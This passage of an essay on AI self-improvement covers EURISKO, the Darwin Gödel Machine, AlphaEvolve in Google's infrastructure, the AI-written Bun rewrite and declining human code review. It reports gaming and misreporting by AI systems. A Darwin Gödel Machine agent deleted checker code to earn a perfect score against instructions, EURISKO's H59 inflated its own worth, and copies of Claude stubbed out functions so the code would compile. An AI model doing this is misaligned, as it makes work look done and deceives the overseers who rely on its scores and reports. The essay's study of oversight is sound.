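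A more direct measure of editing skill is the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. This suggests that the agents got better at changing themselves without breaking anything. But the rate was also 32.5 per cent in the version without an archive, where the agents edited themselves, so self-editing alone didn't bring the improvement. Good parents were probably part of the reason.

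Part of the 11-point difference on SWE-bench could be due to luck or extra spending. A full run took two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, while the runs with an unchanging editor or no archive cost about 10,000 dollars each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three times on Polyglot and got similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent, but they don't report repeats of the weaker versions. The difference is still better evidence of a working loop than anything from EURISKO, because it comes from comparing the full system with a version whose loop was deliberately disabled.

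The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are not evidence of acceleration. Gains tapered off quickly in the version with an unchanging editor and lasted longer in the full system. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The system produced 80 agents in two weeks, or about one every four hours, and the rounds had no obvious reason to get shorter, since the better agents generally cost more to run. Estimating the improvement multiplier k would require measuring how much better each agent is than its parent at producing good children, which a coding benchmark measures only indirectly.

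### Raising the score without improving

Both programs found ways to get a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. In EURISKO, a new rule called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good until he watched it closely. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

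Lenat found it hard to stop this kind of trick, since the rules could change any safeguard he wrote into the program. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it. Another rule caused trouble by rating every rule the program had written as terrible and recommending their deletion. By chance, EURISKO deleted this rule among the first, which ended the problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's case arose in a separate experiment on false reports. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out results of software tests it had not run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's software inserted markers whenever the model really used a tool. The agent could score at most 2 points, and it lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool.

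One agent scored 1.67 after its line had developed ways to detect and remove the invented results. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes by deleting the code that inserted the markers, even though it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

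The researchers found no such cheating when they read through the logs and code changes from the main runs. In those runs, hidden tests that the agent could not control scored its repairs to other people's software. In the experiment on false reports, the evidence of success passed through code that the agent could edit, as in EURISKO. Cheating can also spread, because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents and can pass a trick on to their descendants.

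A managing AI would often be in the same position. Suppose the delivery company judges its AI by the number of faults in the network's error log. The logging program is part of the network, so the AI may repair it, and a "repair" that makes it record fewer errors would look like an improvement in the network. The company could follow Lenat and put the logging program out of the AI's reach, though the AI then couldn't fix it. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile, but operators have to know which programs produce the evidence they use to judge the AI, and in a network that nobody fully understands they may not.

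### What stayed fixed, and what the successors opened

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't retrain the language model, alter the benchmark tests or change the outer procedure, which keeps the archive and chooses the parents. The separate model that proposed improvements also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for later because it is expensive and complicated. They kept the outer procedure fixed for a similar reason. To get one data point on a new way of choosing parents, the system might have to do a whole run, which would take two weeks and cost 22,000 dollars at the rate above.

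The survey of 45 self-improving systems found that most keep their improvement procedure fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two recent systems that can edit theirs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, and credits them with gains in more than one field. Gödel Agent first appeared in 2024, before the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while that program is running.

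The same survey describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which improves its tools during a task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent after the edit is complete. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also a successor, guides its search with a new measure, which is how productive an agent's whole line is. It is named after the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent that is poor at repairing software may still be the ancestor of very good ones, and its own test score won't show that.

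A line's productivity is also much closer to k than a single score is. If later agents reliably had more productive lines than earlier ones with the same amount of computing, the loop would be getting stronger. Gains in several fields, like those of Hyperagents, show that self-editing has broad uses, but they could come from a loop that is already weakening. There is still little evidence on whether the gains grow from one round to the next. All these designs also depend on a capable language model, and unless they retrain it, the limit that Ord expects for improvements to the surrounding software should apply to them.

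### Programs that nobody depended on

The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles the managing AI more closely than EURISKO does. It found and repaired faults in other people's software, and it used the same skill on its own code. EURISKO's main successes were in designing fleets and chips, which don't make a program better at writing rules. Its self-improvement involved a much smaller part of its work, the rules about changing rules.

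People could still follow what both programs did. Lenat read EURISKO's results each morning and could usually tell a good rule from a bad one, although H59 puzzled him for a while. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated its changes without human approval, but its archive keeps each change and records which agent made it. The change that introduced the new editing tool fills a few pages, including its tests, and an ordinary programmer can read it. Zhang and colleagues warn that many rounds of self-editing could produce code too complicated for people to understand, but the experiment ran for only eighty rounds from a very simple starting point, so it did not seriously test this.

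The biggest difference from the delivery company is that nobody relied on either program while it was changing. EURISKO once found a way to overwrite basic parts of the Lisp system it was running on, which Lenat described as destroying its environment. He lost some computing time. Nearly half of the new versions the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code, and the system discarded them. These versions ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they could not affect other computers.

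The delivery AI could also test its changes on a copy of the network and discard the failures. But it has only one real network to run, so it can't keep eighty versions delivering parcels in case a weak one later leads to an excellent one. If the company installs only versions that look better immediately, it is using something close to the rule of always building on the best agent, which gained about 20 points on SWE-bench instead of 30. To get the rest of the gain, the company would have to let the AI develop many weaker versions on copies, and its engineers would then be reading changes to software that had never delivered a parcel.

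## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It improves software and chip designs that Google already depends on. One of its changes helps decide which computer in a data centre takes the next job. Another shortens the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Once Google has a better Gemini, it can use that model in AlphaEvolve to look for ways to train the next one faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, so AlphaEvolve is closer to the delivery company's loop in this respect.

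### A search guided by a scorer

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts when a person supplies a working program, marks the parts the AI may change, and writes a scorer, a second program that runs any version of the first and rates the result. The starting program can be very crude.

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to edit and a few others as examples. It sends these programs and their scores to a language model, which returns edits, each specifying a passage and its replacement. AlphaEvolve makes the edits, runs the scorer and stores promising results. Later rounds build on high-scoring programs, but the database also keeps a variety of designs, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

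The method depends on the scorer because language models often write code that looks right but doesn't work. A search may need thousands of proposals. If an engineer spent an afternoon on each, as the delivery company's engineers did at first, 5,000 proposals would take about twenty working years. The scorer rejects the bad ones automatically, and it can save time by giving every proposal a quick test and running longer tests only on those that pass.

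Novikov and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing the parts one at a time on mathematical problems. Results were clearly worse when the model always started from the same program instead of building on earlier successes. They were also worse with only a small language model. The second result matters for the loop because it suggests that a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve.

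Writing a good scorer can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the delivery company scored route planners only on fuel, for example, the search would favour a planner that left remote parcels for another day. AlphaEvolve can't change the scorer, because it may edit only the marked code, but it can still exploit a mistake in what the scorer measures.

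### A scheduling rule for Borg

Borg is the program that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call the idle part "stranded". Google used AlphaEvolve to look for a better rule for choosing between machines. The rule it found gives each machine a score, and Borg favours the machine with the highest:

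score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. For a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. For a machine with 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free, c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 48 gigabytes of memory free but only one processor to use it. The formula's last two fractions add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule penalises using a larger share of one resource than of the other.

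The search scored each candidate rule with a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. Engineers then compared the new rule with the one Borg was already using, on recent data that the search had not seen. The new rule did better, so they installed it across the whole fleet. They later measured that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which agreed with the simulator's results.

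Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that the rule had been in production for over a year and that the recovery is continuous. The 0.7 per cent therefore persists but does not grow by another 0.7 per cent each month. The evidence is stronger than for most work of this kind. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that score their proposals in simulators or similar tests, and only AlphaEvolve is reported to have been used in production. But Google made the measurement itself, and Novikov and colleagues give neither the size of the fleet nor a margin of error.

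### Why Google chose a readable rule

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network would have chosen machines through a long calculation on numbers that have no individual meaning. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If Borg starts assigning jobs to unexpected machines, an engineer can calculate any machine's score by hand.

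Checking the rule doesn't require understanding all of Borg either, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. An AI can therefore use a six-line change to improve a system too large for any one person to understand. The delivery company's route planner became harder to read as it got better, but the Borg rule shows that this isn't inevitable.

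An engineer who understands every term in the rule still can't tell from reading it why it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources rather than 0.2 or 2 per cent. The amount depends on the mix of jobs Google runs, so the engineer needs the simulator to check whether the rule will still work well next year.

In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler must often decide whether to copy a small function into the places that use it. They used AlphaEvolve to write a new rule for this decision, starting from one that never copied. After a day and a half, the new rule made a large Google search program 5.23 per cent smaller than the standard human-written rule did. The new rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the human-written one. The comparison somewhat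 favours the new rule, because it only has to save space and the human-written rule has a broader job. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rule with several aims would stay so short.

Google had already used a neural network for the same decision. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the readable rule reduced size by an average of 8.79 per cent, compared with 8.52 per cent for the network, so the readable rule performed no worse. In another task, AlphaEvolve found that a constant could replace a complicated ranking used by the compiler, with performance only 0.15 per cent below that of the human rule. A result like this can help engineers understand their system better by showing them a part they barely need.

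A system may still become hard to understand after many such changes. A thousand rules as short as Borg's would come to 6,000 lines, which an engineer could read in a few days and still not be able to predict how the rules interact.

### Faster training for Gemini

Training a language model involves multiplying enormous tables of numbers, called matrices. A chip does this in smaller blocks, called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on fine details of the hardware. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule, and scored each proposed rule by how long the multiplication took on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They collected matrix shapes from actual users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing.

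With the new rule, the routine ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. The new rule changes only how the chip divides up the multiplication, so the mathematics stays the same. Google put the rule into production.

A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so a 1 per cent cut in total training time implies that the routine used to take up roughly 5 per cent of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent, so AlphaEvolve can't keep saving another 1 per cent on the same routine and has to find savings elsewhere.

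The proportional saving in engineers' time was much larger. The paper reports that work which used to take several months now takes days of automated experiments, though the announcement says it used to take weeks. Google has not measured how much this speeds up its research as a whole. If its engineers spend the time saved on other improvements to Gemini, the total benefit to the next model could be greater than the 1 per cent saving.

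### The attention code and the chip circuit

Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word affects the prediction of the next one. Most models use a fast implementation called FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve edited a version that a compiler had already heavily optimised and converted into a form that people rarely edit by hand. The attention code became 32 per cent faster ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15 per cent faster. Each proposal had to match the original's output on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

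This result is weak evidence about the loop, because the code was part of a model that was answering users on graphics processors, so the speed-up did not shorten the training of a new Gemini. Novikov and colleagues report that the scheduling and tiling rules went into production, but they don't report the same for this code.

There is even less evidence that the circuit change made a difference. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip might well have been identical without AlphaEvolve. The paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. It does show that AlphaEvolve can propose changes in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, which makes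 its proposals easier for them to check.

### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind's May 2026 report *AlphaEvolve* describes the agent as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, then the laboratory's chief scientist, said that one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. If Dean's description is accurate, this circuit may have been a bigger improvement than the one from 2025. The report doesn't measure the gain or say whether other design software would have found the circuit.

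AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement rules, which decide what a computer removes from its fast memory when that memory is full. The search took two days, while similar work had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, a new rule cut write amplification by 20 per cent. Write amplification is the amount of data a database physically writes for each unit it is asked to store.

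The report credits AlphaEvolve with insights that cut the storage space needed by software by nearly 9 per cent. This probably refers to the 8.79 per cent reduction reported in *Magellan*. If so, Google's neural network had already achieved most of that reduction, at 8.52 per cent. Programs compiled with the new rule would be only about 0.3 per cent smaller than those compiled with the network.

Some gains outside Google are much larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic, whose problem is much like the delivery company's, improved its routes by 10.4 per cent and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes previously totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year. Given Christiano's point about neglected fields, these gains are not evidence that Google could double Gemini's training speed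 the same way.

In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) explains that a customer supplies an existing algorithm and a goal, and receives readable code. The release supports Hanson's expectation that improvements would spread, but Google's rivals don't automatically get the scheduling rule, which fits Google's own workloads, or the scorers its engineers wrote.

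### Approval and the length of a cycle

AlphaEvolve can generate and discard thousands of programs during a search without anyone approving the individual steps. People choose the problem and write the scorer beforehand, and they decide afterwards whether to use the result. Chip designers approved the circuit, and human experts verified the attention code. Novikov and colleagues describe how the scheduling rule was tested before the rollout, but not who gave the final permission.

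An engineer who approves only the finished rule has far less to read than one who approves every attempt. This makes human approval quick enough to keep, at least while finished rules are short. But the operators then depend on the scorer for everything they can't see in the code.

A single search takes from hours to about a week in the cases Chen and colleagues report. A full cycle takes longer because Google has to put the improvement into its training software, train and test a new Gemini, and install it in AlphaEvolve before using it to search for the next improvement. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said these feedback loops took "on the order of months".

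The cycle may since have become shorter. In a September 2026 podcast interview, reported by the Romanian technology site Playtech in *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said that the company was beginning to see AI speed up the development of AI, and pointed to recent Gemini versions released only weeks apart. But release dates are a poor measure of a full cycle, because teams can work on several versions at once and a new version may be an adjustment to an existing model rather than the result of a full training run.

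### Seventy cycles to double

If every cycle cuts training time by 1 per cent, training takes 0.99<sup>n</sup> of the original time after n cycles, and falls to half after 69. (If each cycle raises speed by 1 per cent instead, halving the time takes 70 cycles.) How long this takes depends on the length of a cycle, and larger savings per cycle shorten it a great deal.

| Training time saved per cycle | Cycles to double speed | With monthly cycles | With three-month cycles | With six-month cycles |
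|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 5.7 years | 17 years | 34 years |
| 5% | 13.5 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 10% | 6.6 | 7 months | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is a gain of 1 per cent about every four days. AlphaEvolve's one published saving in training time is therefore a very small part of the progress people are making with all their tools.

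The table also assumes that every cycle saves the same percentage. Finding ten separate 1 per cent savings in every cycle would reduce 69 cycles to about seven, but growth still wouldn't accelerate unless each cycle made the next one shorter or its saving larger.

Suppose each saving grew in proportion to training speed, so that a 1 per cent gain in speed also made the next saving 1 per cent larger. Training speed would then double after about 50 cycles and double again after about 25 more. If the easiest savings came first, and each was 5 per cent smaller than the one before, k would be 0.95 and training would never become more than about 22 per cent faster. The two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart over the first few cycles, since training would be about 5 per cent faster after five cycles in both.

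Google has not published the series of figures that could distinguish between them. Google Cloud repeated the original figure of 1 per cent in December 2025, and the May 2026 report gives no new figure for training time. Outsiders can't tell whether later savings were larger or smaller, or whether there were any.

One experiment in *Magellan* gives a little evidence on whether models can build on earlier models' work. Chen and colleagues wanted a copying rule that made programs faster rather than smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a rule that never copies, and after 60 rounds its best rule made programs 2.4 per cent slower than the human rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started with the same rule and failed to beat the human rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. But when Gemini 3 Pro started with the older model's best rule, it produced one that made programs 0.61 per cent faster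 than the human rule did.

So neither the better model nor the work it inherited succeeded alone. This is encouraging for the loop, because AlphaEvolve's database makes it easy to pass results from one generation to the next. But this is a single result on one task, and a newer model, an inherited rule and a good deal of extra searching together gained less than 1 per cent over a rule that people had been improving for many years.

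The gains would grow only if faster training made Gemini noticeably better at searching. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve has found. The new model would start with abilities the old one reached only after thousands of attempts, which would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve. They had not yet done this when they wrote the paper.

Testing would also have to become faster. Chen and colleagues say it limits their search, because every proposal to make programs faster requires rebuilding the compiler and timing a large program. A smarter model might need fewer proposals, but it can't make each timing run much shorter. Google DeepMind researchers have since presented Dream-RSI, which, according to Playtech, builds simulators from the records of past searches. An AI can try thousands of search strategies in such a simulator without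 repeating the real experiments. How well those strategies work in the real search will depend on how closely the simulator resembles it.

AlphaEvolve would also need good scorers for much more of AI research. Timing a matrix multiplication takes seconds, but finding out whether a new kind of model is worth a year's work may take most of a year. Novikov and colleagues expect early successes to persuade people to write more scorers. If people have to write each scorer, and some scorers take months to run, those delays will limit how fast the loop can go.

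## The Bun rewrite and whether operators can follow

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was short enough for Google's engineers to read in full. In May 2026 a single engineer accepted about a million lines of AI-written code into Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the web's main programming language. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he had an AI translate Bun into another programming language, Rust, in eleven days.

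The delivery scenario assumes that operators eventually can't follow the system they run. This could mean that they no longer understand how it works, can't tell whether a change to it is safe, or can't stop the AI. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, engineers who have never read the route planner's code can still test it on last month's parcels. Even if they knew every line, they might be unable to switch the planner off because hospitals need the deliveries.

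Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The AI was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he is also describing his employer's product. But he describes the work in detail, including what went wrong, and other people have since examined the code.

### What Sumner delegated

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers write their own instructions for releasing memory. If they forget one, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many faults of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimates that translating the code into Rust by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year, with no time for other work on Bun, and says his team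 would never have done it.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, and other copies of the model worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

About 50 workflows did the translation. Each was a script that gave tasks to many copies of Claude, up to 64 at a time across the project. Typically, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that would have freed the same memory twice, even though the compiler had accepted it.

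At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but at first none of the code worked, and the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, some copies of Claude replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, a shortcut much like the one that gave a Darwin Gödel Machine agent its perfect score. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing the stand-ins by hand, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

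Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May, after it had passed all of Bun's tests. Nine days earlier, according to heise's *AI Porting*, he had told worried users that there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The project also formed a very small closed loop, because the copies of Claude worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which itself runs on Bun. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and on Linux it now typically starts in 464 milliseconds instead of 517. That saving makes almost no difference to how fast Claude could complete the next translation.

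### What he read and what he left to tests

Sumner read the guide and the notes on memory himself. He watched the workflows for most of the eleven days and read their output for signs of trouble. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the original, but he doesn't say how much. He could not have read all of it in that time, because at 500 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

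*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's log, traces 88 recorded changes back to Sumner's own computer, a little over 1 per cent of the 6,502 he counts. Those 88 include decisions about the program's structure and the final merge. Sumner directed the process and checked a sample of its results.

For the rest he relied on tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the team could run the same ones on the Zig and Rust versions. On one of the systems they used, the suite made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner says nobody deleted or skipped a test to get a pass, and he confirmed for himself that the tests were running. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also considers this language-independent test suite crucial to the project.

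Sumner could still understand the result because he had asked for a translation rather than a redesign. The Rust code keeps the structure of the Zig code, often function by function, and he says anyone who understood the old version will understand the new one. He had written Bun's first version over a year, without AI. The delivery company's engineers don't have this advantage, because their route planner was redesigned.

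### The faults that got through

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, a single line of the Zig program added a file to a list and checked that the addition had worked. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the version people download, and the instruction to add the file was removed with it. The program worked when developers tested it in debug mode but failed for some users. Two AI reviewers had approved the line, and a person comparing the versions could easily have approved it too.

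Another fault was a temporary number that Claude had put in to be corrected later. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reported that a user had found a function that could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer held, in code marked as safe from that mistake. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections in passages marked "unsafe", and Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 places where the code did so. By July, according to Sumner, these passages made up about 4 per cent of the code. Many are unavoidable because Bun uses libraries in other languages, but people still have to make sure the unsafe passages don't contain the mistakes that the move to Rust was meant to prevent.

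Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that no longer occur in the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, tested for two that had caused it trouble. In one test, memory use on the old version exceeded 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. On the Rust version it levelled off at roughly 118 megabytes, even over 4,096 rounds. In the other, a database connection that used to lock up after a restart recovered.

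In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, so the new Bun was already running on a very large number of computers. Bun released it to everyone as version 1.4 on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues but does not list how many came from the translation, so the true number of new faults may be well above 19.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust these tests to check a million unreviewed lines when they had missed so many faults in the Zig code. Kelley is not neutral, since he leads the Zig project, which used to receive 60,000 dollars a year from Sumner, and the two fell out badly, but his question is a good one. Part of the answer is that a translation has to meet a lower standard. If the Rust version keeps an old fault, nobody is worse off, so the tests need only find differences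 between the two versions. But users' programs rely on many behaviours that no test checks, and the 19 faults were all differences that the tests had missed.

An experiment on smaller programs shows how large such gaps can be. C2SaferRust uses an AI to rewrite C programs in Rust, and keeps a rewrite only if the tests still pass. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) compared four of its programs with the originals on 8,574 cases and found nine defects, all in rewrites logged as passing. One program lost the last 4,095 bytes of a file used in its own test, but the test missed the error because it discarded the output.

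The researchers then tested their own method by planting 1,892 bugs, and it caught only 20 per cent of them. Of 935 missed bugs that might have mattered, about two-thirds were in code that the test cases never ran. Sumner doesn't report a trial like this for Bun. The delivery company could plant a few hundred harmless faults in a copy of its network and count how many its tests catch. It would learn much more from this than from the number of tests it has.

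Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams can repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and enough money. The delivery company has the money, but its oldest programs are undocumented, so it would first have to find out what they are supposed to do and build the tests.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

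Sumner is an unusually expert engineer, and the Bun rewrite was a single project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they merged. They did so in about ten months.

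| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Proposed changes that were merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also hired or recruited more reviewers, but their number grew only 1.5-fold while total output grew 3.1-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. The number of changes that no person reviewed still rose about ninefold, because total output grew and the unreviewed share rose from 11 to 32 per cent.

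The extra changes don't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it. As He and colleagues point out, their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. They also didn't test whether the developers understood the changes they approved.

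The size of the gain is uncertain too. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so early or heavy users may have differed from the rest in other ways. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusted for company-wide trends, they estimated a gain of about 1.5-fold instead of twofold. Some of their other methods gave much smaller estimates. They also chose a company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and they regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

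Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an AI will help least with tangled old software, which is what the delivery company most wants it to sort out.

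Public code shows a similar decline in human review, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no signs of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among heavily automated accounts, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. For projects active throughout the period, it fell only to about 40 per cent.

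*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. Newcomers to a project got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments than human changes, so reviewers don't always accept AI code without scrutiny.

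### The practice that operators lose

Minsky warned in 1984 about programs whose owners no longer choose how they work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already described a more ordinary problem in factories and power plants. She observed that automation leaves operators with two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails. To take over, they need the manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to work out what is wrong. Inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions when they move a process to a new level, which experienced operators can do in a few smooth steps. Manual skill and knowledge both fade without use, and a system that works well gives operators little chance to use them.

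The faults left for people also tend to be those the automation couldn't handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Clark quotes the paper's point that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same argument to office workers who supervise AI agents.

Sumner could supervise 64 copies of Claude because he had spent five years working on Bun, much of it without Claude's help. His rule during the translation was to fix the process that produced a fault and let Claude fix the fault itself. Bun's team now runs a program that searches for faults around the clock and sends them to Claude to fix, and people review the results. This is efficient, but an engineer who joins the team today will get far less practice at the work that taught Sumner what to look for.

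Direct evidence on how well people understand AI-written code is mixed. He and colleagues cite *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), by Martin-Lopez and others, as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership of the code. They also cite *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment in which Borg and others asked developers to extend code that someone else had written with or without AI. The code written with AI was no harder to maintain. Both results can be true, because the person who uses the AI may learn less, while a newcomer has to learn the code from scratch whoever wrote it. The delivery company is in trouble only when everyone working on the code is new to it.

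One reply to Bainbridge is that operators no longer need to understand every line. They can write down what a program must do, test whether it does so, and have other AIs check it for mistakes. Large companies already work much like this, since no manager reads all the code the staff write. The Bun translation is good evidence for this reply. Its guide was about 600 lines long, so a person could read it in an afternoon. Together with the tests and AI reviewers, the guide produced a working program from a million lines that nobody had read in full.

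But much of that work had already been done in the old program, which defined what Bun should do in thousands of small cases. Once an AI starts redesigning a system, there is no old version that the new one has to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do in each case and write tests for it. That takes the kind of knowledge that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. AI reviewers help with the checking, but Bun's were copies of the model that had written the code. Hiding the writer's reasoning from them removed one source of bias but could not remove any blind spot that all the copies shared.

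So operators who no longer understand the system in detail may still be able to check a repair or a translation, but checking a redesign without that understanding is much harder.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Parcel delivery isn't on the list. Even in a power grid, the category is narrow, because the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. An AI that shuts down an overheating transformer fits that description well. An AI that manages the whole grid may not, although its mistakes could do far more damage.

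Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant "capacities and limitations", notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. None of this requires anyone to read all the code. An overseer who knows which situations the tests have never covered may understand a system's limits better than a programmer who has read half the code.

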